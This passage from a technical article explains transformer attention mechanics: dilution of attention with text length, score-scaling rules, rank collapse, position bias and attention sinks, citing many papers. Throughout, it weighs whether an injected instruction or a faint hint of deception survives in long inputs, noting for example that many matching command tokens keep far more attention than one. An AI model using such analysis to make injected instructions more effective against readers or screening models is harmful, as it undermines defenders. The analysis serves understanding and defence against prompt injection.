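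Liu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Krause Synchronization Transformers*, built an attention mechanism on this idea. It bases the weights on the distance between query and key, using

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ is a learned range. Each token then considers only a window of nearby positions, keeps the k highest values of s in that window, and divides them by their sum to get attention weights.

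Expanding the square in the distance formula gives the inner product used in ordinary attention, a term that lowers the weight of long keys, and a term with the query's length that cancels when the weights are normalized. The formula therefore changes attention fairly little, and most of the restriction comes from the window and the limit of k tokens. Neither is quite the Hegselmann–Krause rule. The window depends on position in the text rather than similarity, and a token keeps its k best matches even if all of them are far away, with weights that may be tiny but aren't zero.

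Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary attention completely in image models. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the accuracy of one of their base-size models rose from 72.2% to 74.5% with about a third less computation. The attention patterns of different heads also became more varied.

In language models, where long-range connections are valuable, they added the new mechanism only as a second path beside ordinary attention. In Llama3-8B, this path had a window of 32 tokens and kept 16 of them. They compared this model with one fine-tuned the same way but without the extra path.

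| Test | Fine-tuned Llama3-8B | With the Krause path |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| CB | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 77.8% |
| MNLI | 59.5% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| IFEval | 32.7% | 34.0% |

Most of the gains are small. The CB percentages match 34 and 36 correct answers out of 56. On MNLI, accuracy with each type of answer weighted equally fell from 55.3% to 53.7%. None of these tests measures whether a rare signal survives. The Llama results also can't establish that the tokens form lasting clusters, because ordinary attention is still there.

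### How feed-forward layers can steer tokens

Feed-forward layers could keep clusters apart or push them together, whatever attention does. In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) add such a layer to the sphere model and treat it as a control. This control pushes each token in a way that depends on the token's own position but not on the other tokens.

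Attention averages vectors of length 1, and the result has length at most 1, so its pull is never stronger than the norm of V, the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. A feed-forward layer that pushes tokens towards a chosen point more strongly than this will overpower attention. Maranzatto and colleagues prove that one hidden neuron is enough to bring tokens arbitrarily close to any target, for any query, key and value matrices and almost all starting positions. However, the neuron needs a specially designed response function that ordinary transformers don't have.

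They also show that a weaker feed-forward layer can fail to hold the tokens at the target. If V turns every vector by 90 degrees, attention pulls the tokens sideways at full strength even after they have all reached the target. With random matrices, attention usually gathered the tokens by itself, and the feed-forward layer determined where they gathered.

The same construction works with several targets. The feed-forward layer divides the sphere into regions and pushes the tokens in each region towards that region's target. If one region contained the vectors of commands, even a single command token could stay separate from thousands of ordinary ones, because the push doesn't depend on how many tokens are nearby. But the differences among commands would shrink, so the network might still distinguish commands from ordinary tokens but not from each other.

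To see whether real feed-forward layers are strong enough, Maranzatto and colleagues compared the layers' strongest push with an upper limit on attention's pull in three small language models. The two were often similar in size. The feed-forward push was larger in several early layers of nanoGPT, and in a few middle layers and again near the end of Pythia-410M. In TinyLlama it was small in most layers but came close to the limit in the last one.

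These are the largest pushes a search over all directions could find, and the pushes on a typical token may be much weaker. Further experiments by Maranzatto and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers dominate only in small regions. A small region could be enough for a rare signal, but their measurements don't show which tokens fall into one.

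## How one token's share of attention shrinks as the text grows

A signal can also fade within a single layer. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so each sentence added to a document leaves less attention for an injected instruction.

### The share formula

Suppose one token's score is higher by g than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all equal. After softmax, the leading token counts as much as e^g of its competitors. Its attention weight is

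$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+(n-1)}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}.$$

With a score gap of 5, the token gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 0.15% among 100,000, a decline called dilution. To keep half of the attention among n tokens, its weight must equal the combined weight of all the others, which requires a score gap of ln(n − 1).

| Tokens | Weight at g = 5 | Weight at g = 10 | Weight at g = 15 | Gap needed for half |
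|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.9997 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 0.77 | 13.8 |

The required gap grows by only 0.69 each time the text doubles in length, so a small difference in the gap can matter more than a large difference in length.

The attention shares of tokens that carry the same signal add up. In a text of 10,000 tokens with a gap of 5, a single command token gets 1.5% of the attention, while 20 command tokens together get 23%. A hint of deception that depends on one telling word is therefore more easily diluted than an instruction of 20 words that all match a head's query.

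In real text, the other tokens have unequal scores, and those scoring closest to the leading token reduce its share most. A token that ties with the leading token takes as much attention as 148 tokens that score 5 lower, or about 22,000 that score 10 lower.

### Why bounded scores must spread out

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that dilution eventually affects every token if scores stay within fixed limits. If the scores of all n tokens lie between m and M, the numerator of any attention weight is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n times e^m, so each weight is at most e^(M − m)/n. By the same reasoning, each weight is at least e^(m − M)/n. All the weights, including the largest, are therefore of order 1/n.

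They also show that such limits exist in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. The starting vectors come from a finite list, an average stays within the range of the values averaged, and a continuous feed-forward layer turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. The limits on the scores therefore don't depend on text length, although they may be very wide.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% for 16 items to 89.7% for 128, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, and the head's attention spread out as the sets grew. Dilution may not explain the whole drop, because larger sets, with values drawn from the same distribution, also contained more items almost as large as the maximum. Sharpening the attention at test time, by an amount that depended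 on how spread out it was, raised accuracy only to 57.7% for 1,024 items and 14.0% for 16,384.

The lemma leaves open what happens at realistic lengths when the gap between the highest and lowest scores is large. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap for each head in two older Google models, using a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The average was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a gap of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention. But the largest gaps in the two models were 14.8 and 32.7. A token that scored 14.8 above all others would get half of the attention in a text of 2.6 million tokens, and one that scored 32.7 above them would get half in a text of more than 100 trillion.

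Those are upper limits, since most of the other tokens score well above the lowest one. Still, a head that scores commands very highly could keep attending to an injected instruction at any length that current models accept, even if the average head could not.

### Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length

The obvious remedy is to widen the gaps between scores as the text gets longer. If a model multiplies all its scores by a factor β, a gap of g becomes βg, and the leading token keeps half of the attention when βg = ln(n − 1). To maintain that share with a fixed g, β has to grow like ln n.

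Some of Alibaba's Qwen models apply this rule to texts longer than those they trained on. They multiply the scores by ln n divided by the logarithm of the training length. For a training length of 8,192 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the factor is 15/13, or about 1.15. This raises a gap of 9.0 to 10.4, so a token with just enough of a gap to get half of the attention at the training length still gets half at the new length.

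Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, builds the same idea into training. Each head multiplies its scores by s ln n, where s is a learned number. The leading token's weight becomes

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sg}},$$

which goes to 1 as the text grows if sg is above 1, and to 0 if it is below. In one of Nakanishi's examples, the gap is 5 and s = 0.43, so sg = 2.15. The token then gets more than 99.9% of the attention at both 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, compared with 13% and 0.15% under ordinary softmax.

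Nakanishi found this form by having a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate factor for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned factors closely followed a logarithm plus a constant. Models with the new softmax could find planted facts fairly reliably in texts about ten times as long as their training texts. The comparison with the ordinary model probably overstates how much preventing dilution helped. To reach these lengths, Nakanishi changed a position-encoding setting 50-fold without retraining, and this made the ordinary model worse even on short texts.

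Sharpening also helps only the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a hint of deception scores 2 below the top token and so gets 0.14 times that token's weight. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 reduces this to 0.05. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts with distracting passages, found that mild sharpening at test time consistently worsened performance.

### Too little sharpening and too much

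Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, study where the right factor lies in a version of the simplified transformer from the previous section. Every two tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ, so a token's score is β for itself and βρ for every other token, a gap of β(1 − ρ). By the share formula, it gives itself half of its attention when

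$$\beta\approx\frac{\ln n}{1-\rho}.$$

They prove that attention changes abruptly at this point as n grows. If β is a smaller multiple of ln n, each token attends almost equally to all others, and without a skip connection all the tokens merge in a single layer. If β is a larger multiple, each token attends only to itself. A minority signal therefore reaches other tokens at only about 1/n of its strength below this point, and doesn't reach them at all above it.

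A skip connection makes tokens merge less but doesn't change where the boundary lies. If ρ = 0.5 and the skip connection contributes a vector of the same length as the token's normalized one, the similarity between tokens rises to 0.8 below the boundary and 0.64 at the boundary, and stays at 0.5 above it. When similarities vary from pair to pair, there can also be a middle range in which each token attends to a few others that resemble it.

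Tokens attend to themselves in this model because no vector can match a token better than its own. In a trained head, another token can have the top score, and extreme sharpening would then preserve that token's signal and suppress all others.

### Counting the rivals near the top

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* assumes normally distributed scores and finds a critical factor of order √(ln n), rather than the ln n found in other analyses. The highest of n such scores grows like √(2 ln n), so the gap between it and the average score widens as the text grows, and the factor doesn't need to grow as fast.

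Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain such differences by counting how many tokens score close to the top. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical factor is

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

By the share formula, N tokens with scores t below the top together outweigh the leading token unless βt is more than about ln N. The critical factor Λ is the largest β needed to overcome any such group. Hayase and Karakida prove that, as the text grows, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if β becomes much smaller than Λ, and one token gets all the attention if β becomes much larger.

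For example, suppose 9 tokens score 0.5 below the leader and another 99,990 score 10 below it. The close group requires a factor of (ln 10)/0.5 = 4.6, while the whole text requires only (ln 100,000)/10 = 1.15. At a factor of 1.15, the leader gets 14% of the attention and the 9 close tokens get most of the rest. At 4.6, the leader gets 53%. A rule that sets the factor from the text's length alone would not account for the close group.

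The rules that people have proposed correspond to different assumptions about N(t).

| Rule or model | How the factor grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed scores | √(ln n) |
| Qwen, Nakanishi, Chen and colleagues | ln n |
| YaRN | (ln n)² |
| Random tokens on a sphere in d dimensions | n^(2/(d − 1)) |

YaRN is a method for extending trained models to longer texts. It multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that depends on ln n, which multiplies the scores by the square of that factor.

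Hayase and Karakida tested their theory on Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training length of 8,192 tokens. They raised the model's usual correction factor to different powers and checked which gave the best text predictions on books and scientific papers. The best power was about 2.5 for texts of 16,384 tokens and 2 for texts of 32,768. Estimates from the attention scores alone were similar, about 2.3 and 1.75. The best factors at the ends of these texts were therefore about 1.20 and 1.33, compared with 1.08 and 1.15 under Qwen's own rule.

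They also trained GPT-124M, a small model, with a learned factor for each length up to 1,024 tokens. These factors grew roughly like ln n raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.46, while estimates from the attention scores put the power between 0.52 and 0.69. Powers below 1 seem to conflict with Nakanishi's logarithm, but he added a constant to his curve and they did not. If that constant is positive, fitting a curve like his without it will also give a power below 1.

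The agreement supports the idea that close rivals determine the right factor. However, the theory doesn't predict the scores from a model's design or training, so they have to be measured first. The best factor for predicting ordinary text also may not be the best for preserving a rare signal in it.

The last row of the table comes from *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which places tokens at random on a sphere in d dimensions and considers one fixed query. With a factor of β, the query attends mainly to tokens within a distance of about 1/√β. The number of these tokens is proportional to nβ^(−(d − 1)/2), so it stays constant if β grows like n^(2/(d − 1)). With a smaller factor, attention averages over ever more tokens, and updates through a skip connection tend to push vectors towards regions where tokens are dense, which is unfavorable for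 a rare token. With a larger factor, all attention goes to the nearest token.

When a text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, this rule multiplies the factor by 2.5 for d = 11 but only by 1.1 for d = 101, compared with 1.7 for ln n. The result relies on the text containing tokens very close to the query. In 101 dimensions, the best match among 100,000 random tokens has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so the formula applies only to texts much longer than any model reads. The relevant d is the dimension of the region the tokens occupy, though, which may be much smaller than the number of components in their vectors.

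### Rank collapse in width

Dilution can make all tokens alike within one layer. If every token spreads its attention thinly over the same long text, all tokens receive nearly the same average. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) call this "rank collapse in width" in *Mind the Gap*. Width is the number of tokens, and the term distinguishes this collapse from the one that builds up over many layers.

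The analysis assumes a layer with random weights, as it is before training, and token vectors that are perpendicular to each other. As the number of tokens n grows, attention passes on at full strength what all tokens have in common but shrinks every other pattern to a size of order 1/√n. With 10,000 tokens, one layer shrinks the differences between tokens roughly a hundredfold, up to a constant that depends on the weights. In simulations, skip connections and normalization didn't prevent these differences from collapsing.

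One proposed remedy is to subtract 1/n from every attention weight. This removes the plain average that all tokens receive, and the remaining output varies in many directions instead of one. But it doesn't give a rare token a larger share. In a random layer, the remaining weights are still of order 1/n, so the rare token's content reaches other tokens as faintly as before, though without a large common vector added to it.

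Nait Saada and colleagues also observed the collapse in untrained versions of BERT and similar models on real text. The proof doesn't cover trained models, whose heads can have large score gaps.

### How peaked attention is in trained models

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer texts have more concentrated attention at every length tested, so training appears to counteract some of the dilution. But the concentrated attention may go to an attention sink, a token that receives much attention and contributes little content. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model directed only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the text after standard fine-tuning. A training method designed to prevent dilution raised this to 41.4%.

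A relevant passage's share of attention still falls as the text grows, though more slowly than 1/n. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six models that screen text for unsafe content. When harmless filler lengthened the text from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, although the text had become 128 times as long. When copies of the unsafe passage lengthened the text instead, total attention to those copies rose. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also found that accuracy and attention to the relevant tokens both dropped sharply as the text grew.

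Passages that closely resemble the relevant one receive far more attention than unrelated filler. In *The First Drop of Ink*, the first few such passages scored about 8 higher than unrelated ones, so each received as much attention as nearly 3,000 of them. When 90% of the distracting passages were similar to the relevant one, the gap fell to about 4.1, or a factor of 60 in attention.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared neutral filler with competing statements in five small models. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to recall the number. With up to 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. When statements of the same form replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same object a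 different number. Some of it was unavoidable, because a text with two codes for the river doesn't determine which one is correct.

Liu also measured the share of attention that the original statement kept. In the eight heads that attended most to that statement, the share fell from 51–77% in short texts to 17–31% among competing statements. The share explained 35–58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly fell until the share reached about 35%, then dropped steeply. Liu did not alter the attention to test whether it caused the errors. The question at the end of the text also named what to look for, whereas usually no question points to a passing hint of deception.

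Even when only a few tokens have large weights, the others can together hold most of the attention. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, measured several Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-OSS models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They counted the tokens whose weight was more than a tenth of the largest weight. The count was typically 1 to 7 in concentrated heads, and 12 to 19 in the more spread-out heads of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS at the longest lengths. The largest weight could fall as the text grew, even while this count stayed small. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 61% of all tokens are needed to cover 90% of the attention.

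The top token's share of attention depends on how quickly scores fall from one rank to the next. If the token at rank j scores 2 ln j below the top, its weight is 1/j² of the largest. These fractions sum to about 1.64, so the top token keeps more than half of the attention however long the text is. If the gap is 0.5 ln j, the top token gets only 0.16% among 100,000 tokens. Yang and Li prove that the dividing line between these cases is at ln j. To keep its share, the top token needs gaps that keep growing, which bounded scores can't provide forever. At rank 100,000, however, a gap of 2 ln j is 23, which is within the largest spread in Gemma 7B, 32.7.

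Sparse attention, in which each token attends only to a selected subset of the text, avoids part of the problem. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly use it. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), the 2,048 selected tokens, one in 16, accounted for about 80% of full attention, and the model predicted text almost as well as it did with full attention. With 2,048 competitors, a token needs a gap of only 7.6 to keep half of the attention, even in a text of a million tokens.

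If the selection step omits a token, that token gets a weight of exactly zero in that layer rather than a small share, so no later value matrix can amplify its contribution. Some methods select whole blocks of neighboring tokens based on a summary of each block, and Kubicek and colleagues note that the summary may hide a single relevant token. The selection step would probably still keep a conspicuous command, but it might drop one odd remark in a routine paragraph.

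## Why a token's position changes its influence

Within a single layer, two tokens with the same score get the same attention weight, wherever they appear in the text. Over several layers, their influence can still differ widely, because the causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the last token than it gives late ones.

### Four tokens with equal attention

Suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and the value matrices leave vectors unchanged. The attention weights are

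$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1/2&1/2&0&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\1/4&1/4&1/4&1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, the last token, token 4, is an equal mix of all four starting vectors. In the second layer it averages the four tokens again, but tokens 2 to 4 are now mixtures. Token 1 still contains only its own content, which also makes up half of token 2, a third of token 3 and a quarter of token 4. Token 1's share of the last token is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52. Token 4's own share falls to 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.06, because no other token contains any of its content.

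| Shares of the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| After 3 layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After 3 layers with skip connections | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The last row replaces P with (I + P)/2, the simplest form of a skip connection. The shares now form a U shape, highest at the two ends and lowest at token 3.

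The same calculation gives a more uneven result for a long text. Suppose each of 30 layers adds 0.1 times the attention average to every token, and the text has 10,000 tokens. The first tenth of the text supplies about 49% of the last token's final content, the middle fifth supplies 8%, and the last token's own starting vector supplies 6%. A token near position 100 has about 26 times the influence of one near position 6,000. The tokens just before the last one have less influence than those in the middle, so the mask and the skip connection can't explain why a model would give more weight to the last few sentences of a text.

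Content can outweigh position, though, if a head gives some tokens much higher scores than others.

### Paths to the last token

At each layer, information can stay at its token or move to a later one. The number of paths from token i to token n through L layers is

$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With four tokens and three layers, tokens 1 to 4 have 10, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the last token. In a network with 32 layers, the last token has one path to itself, the token just before it has 32, and the token ten places back has 1.1 billion. The first of 10,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰.

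These counts exaggerate the differences in influence, because most paths carry almost no weight. In the example without skip connections, token 1's share of 0.72 includes 0.25 from a single path, which stays at token 1 for two layers and then goes straight to token 4. The other nine paths together contribute 0.47.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, turn path counting into a bound on how much the last token can depend on an earlier one:

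$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\|\;\le\; C\sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } n}\;\prod_{\text{steps}}\bar a.$$

The left side measures how much the last token's final vector changes when token i's starting vector changes slightly. Each step in a path contributes a factor ā, which is the attention weight divided by a constant that stands for normalization. If the path stays at the same token, ā also includes an added 1 for the skip connection. C mainly accounts for the feed-forward layers.

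Barbero and colleagues call it over-squashing when this sensitivity becomes very small. The term comes from graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbors. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that the number of nodes feeding into one fixed-size vector can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has three neighbors, that number can reach about 59,000 after ten layers. Distance alone is not an obstacle under full causal attention, but the last token's vector must still hold everything the model needs to predict the next word.

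Barbero and colleagues simplify their analysis by summarizing normalization with constants and treating the attention weights as fixed. Fixed weights leave out an important kind of influence, because a token can also change where other tokens attend. For example, a question that names a river can determine which fact a head retrieves, even if nothing from the question's value vectors appears in the answer.

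The result is also only an upper bound. Contributions along different paths can cancel, so a large bound doesn't guarantee a large influence. If each feed-forward layer contributes a factor of 2 to C, C exceeds 4 billion after 32 layers. C is the same for all tokens, so the bound is more useful for comparing positions than for estimating how faint a signal becomes.

### Texts that differ only in a repeated token

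Barbero and colleagues also prove that a model can lose the difference between a text and a copy with its final token repeated once. If the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance, the final vectors of the two texts' last tokens get arbitrarily close as the texts grow.

A plain average behaves the same way. Suppose half of the digits in a text are 1s, including the last, and the rest are 0s. Their average is 0.5. Adding another 1 at the end raises the average to 0.5098 if there were 50 digits, but only to 0.5005 if there were 1,000. In bfloat16, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so the computer rounds 0.5005 to 0.5, and the longer text has the same average with and without the extra 1. A model that had only this average couldn't count the 1s correctly in both cases. The theorem that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors is consistent with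 this because it assumes exact arithmetic.

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, a run of 1s followed by a single 0 and asked for the last digit. It began answering 1 once the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and it was asked for the first digit. It also did better with a hint that the answer might not be 1, or when 1s and 0s alternated.

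Another test used Gemma 7B, a smaller open model, to compare the internal vectors for pairs of sequences that differed by one extra 1. At a length of about 50, the difference between the final vectors was close to the rounding limit. When the digits varied, this happened at longer lengths. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

The theorem fits the Gemma test better than the Gemini one. A run that ends in 0 and a run that ends in 1 have different last tokens, and the skip connection can preserve that difference. In the Gemini test, the question also came after the digits, so the model had to retrieve the 0 from an earlier position. Since a hint helped, the 0 was probably still in its own token's vector, and the attention heads had failed to pick it out. Barbero and colleagues concede that RoPE, a common way of encoding position, may not meet the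 theorem's condition, although they saw the same convergence in simulations with several encodings.

Models much newer than Gemini 1.5 have had trouble with the ends of lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last of four letters without letting it reason first, and it was wrong 27% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, could name the nth item from the start of a 20-item list 84% of the time, but the nth item from the end only 16% of the time, even though it could count the items almost perfectly.

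Dilution and rounding are unlikely causes in lists this short. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models label each item with its position from the start, so counting from the end requires a subtraction they haven't learned to do reliably. Reasoning before answering raised the average accuracy of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63% to 94%. A model that can't name an item near the end of a list may therefore still have that item's signal intact.

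### How masks and position encodings combine

Many models encode distance in their attention scores. One method, the decay mask, subtracts m times the distance from each score, so a token's weight falls by a factor of e^m with each step back. RoPE instead rotates every query and key by angles proportional to their positions, which makes each score depend on the distance between the two tokens.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how these methods interact with the causal mask over many layers. Its model has only attention, with one head per layer and no skip connections. With the mask alone, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added. A sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, slows this but doesn't stop it.

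With a decay mask, the share of a token x places before the last one is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

where t is one less than the number of layers. The first factor is the number of paths, which grows with distance, and the second is the decay. Their product is largest at about x = t/(e^m − 1). For m = 0.1, this is 285 tokens back in a 31-layer stack and 570 tokens back in a 61-layer one. For m = 0.5 and 31 layers, it is 46 tokens back. Influence in a long text therefore peaks some distance before the end and falls off on both sides, which is the opposite of a U shape.

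RoPE has a much weaker effect in the analysis, which considers only RoPE's slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Attention then falls with distance roughly as e^(−c(x/10,000)²), where x is the distance in tokens and c is a constant. At 1,000 tokens, the exponent is only −0.01c.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks of this kind to find a matching item among eight and report its label. They placed the matching item at random positions during training, then tested the networks on sequences where the same item appeared at two positions with different labels. Deeper networks favored the earlier position more strongly. The decay mask reduced this preference more than RoPE did. A U-shaped pattern appeared only in networks whose training data put the answer at the beginning or the end.

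*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) instead attributes the U shape to the architecture. It reports the pattern in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks, with or without RoPE, and finds that the dip in the middle became relatively deeper during the first 100 training steps of a small Qwen2 model. The disagreement may come from skip connections, which Wu and colleagues left out and which were enough to produce a U shape in the four-token example.

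*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes skip connections and also finds broad, often U-shaped patterns of influence at finite depth. With infinitely many layers, influence in its model no longer has to collapse onto the first token; whether it does depends on the total amount of mixing across layers. However, an architecture's starting bias doesn't determine how well a trained model answers questions about each part of a text.

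### Facts lost in the middle

Nelson Liu and colleagues named this problem in *Lost in the Middle*. They put a document containing the answer to a question at different places among other documents. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. They placed the relevant document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and compared each model's best position with its worst.

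| Model | Gap in English | Average gap over four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

Most models still did slightly better at the ends than in the middle. But a gap of 2.1 points is only about 10 questions out of 500, and chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores even if position had no effect. Letting the DeepSeek models reason at length made their accuracy more even across positions. In about two-thirds of the questions where reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2, it helped the model reconcile conflicting documents or identify the relevant one.

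The effect also depends on the task. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted stated facts almost perfectly from any depth in a text. On questions that required an inference, Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the relevant facts were in the middle of the text, and recovered when they were towards the end. Position can also matter a lot in short prompts. When Li and colleagues moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions from A to D, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

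Some of the original effect may come from what models learn to retrieve. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that attributes the U shape mainly to the demands of retrieval during training. It also cites a finding that position matters little in practical search systems, because a good position helps distracting passages as much as relevant ones.

For explicit questions, losing facts in the middle of the input is now a minor problem in the largest models tested, but it persists in small models and in harder tasks.

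### Why models attend to the first token

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it only marks the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so it adds little to the heads' output.

An attention sink with a value vector close to zero lets a head do almost nothing when the text contains nothing relevant to it, even though the head's attention weights must sum to 1. If the head puts 90% of its attention on the sink, it adds only about a tenth of what it would otherwise add. According to one prominent explanation, models learn to do this because long texts and many layers would otherwise mix the tokens too much.

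In the earlier example of rank collapse, each layer added 0.1 times the mean to every token, and the mean grew 304-fold over 60 layers. If a sink with a value vector of zero receives 90% of the attention, each layer adds only 0.01 times the mean. The mean then grows only 1.8-fold, and the tokens remain much easier to tell apart. But in each layer, a rare token's signal also passes to other tokens at a tenth of the strength it would have without the sink.

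A sink can also act as a threshold. Suppose a head attends to commands in a text of 10,000 tokens, and the sink scores 12 higher than ordinary tokens. Without a command, the sink gets 94% of the attention. A clear command that scores 16 higher than ordinary tokens gets 98%, so the sink barely affects it. A faint cue that scores 8 higher would get 23% without the sink but only 1.7% with it. If heads work this way, sinks suppress a hint of deception more than a blunt injected instruction.

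### Whether a sink abstains or has influence

In the opinion model, a sink is either a member with great influence or a way for the others to abstain. Its large attention weights suggest influence, but the shortness of its value vector is evidence for abstention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, across several models, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that a head that puts all its attention on the sink outputs the sink's value vector, so it adds nothing only if that vector is zero. Small networks trained to switch a head off for certain inputs learned sinks with values near zero.

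Other experiments gave models a different way to avoid mixing in information from other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a version of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the attention weights sum to less than 1. This change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added an extra sink token to diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining it. The models improved even when this token's vector was fixed at zero, so it carried no information.

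The best evidence that the sink influences the model's output comes from *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026). *Contribution Weights* found that the sink's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while other tokens' value vectors have a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. Shrinking the sink's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model's text predictions steadily worse. It should have made little difference if the sink only absorbed spare attention.

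Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up when a head attends weakly to many tokens. Suppose the other tokens' value vectors average 1 in some shared direction, and the sink's value vector is −0.2 in that direction. If the sink gets 83% of the attention, the head's output in that direction is 0.17 × 1 − 0.83 × 0.2, or about zero. If the sink's value vector were zero, the output would still be 0.17. The cancellation would also remove a weak signal along the shared direction, but not one in another direction.

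These findings are compatible because a token can have an effect without carrying information about the text. The first token attends only to itself, so a start marker that opens every text has the same value vectors at each layer, whatever text follows. The sink therefore contributes a fixed correction, scaled by the attention each token gives it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several types of media, likewise describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all tokens.

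A sink elsewhere in the input can carry more information. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that in models that read both images and text, sinks also form on image patches with little content of their own. Such a patch can gather information from whatever it attends to. The paper also cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information that affects the output. If so, a signal that reached the sink could spread to every token that attends to it.

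## Do planted facts and injected instructions survive in long texts?

Many language models can find one sentence in a text of 100,000 tokens and repeat it word for word. That would be very hard if every attention head averaged evenly over the text. The usual planted-fact test works like the magic-number test in the first section. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a version in which the planted sentence contains a passphrase of five random characters. The model can't know the passphrase from its training, and its answer counts as correct only if it includes those exact characters.

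### Heads that copy instead of averaging

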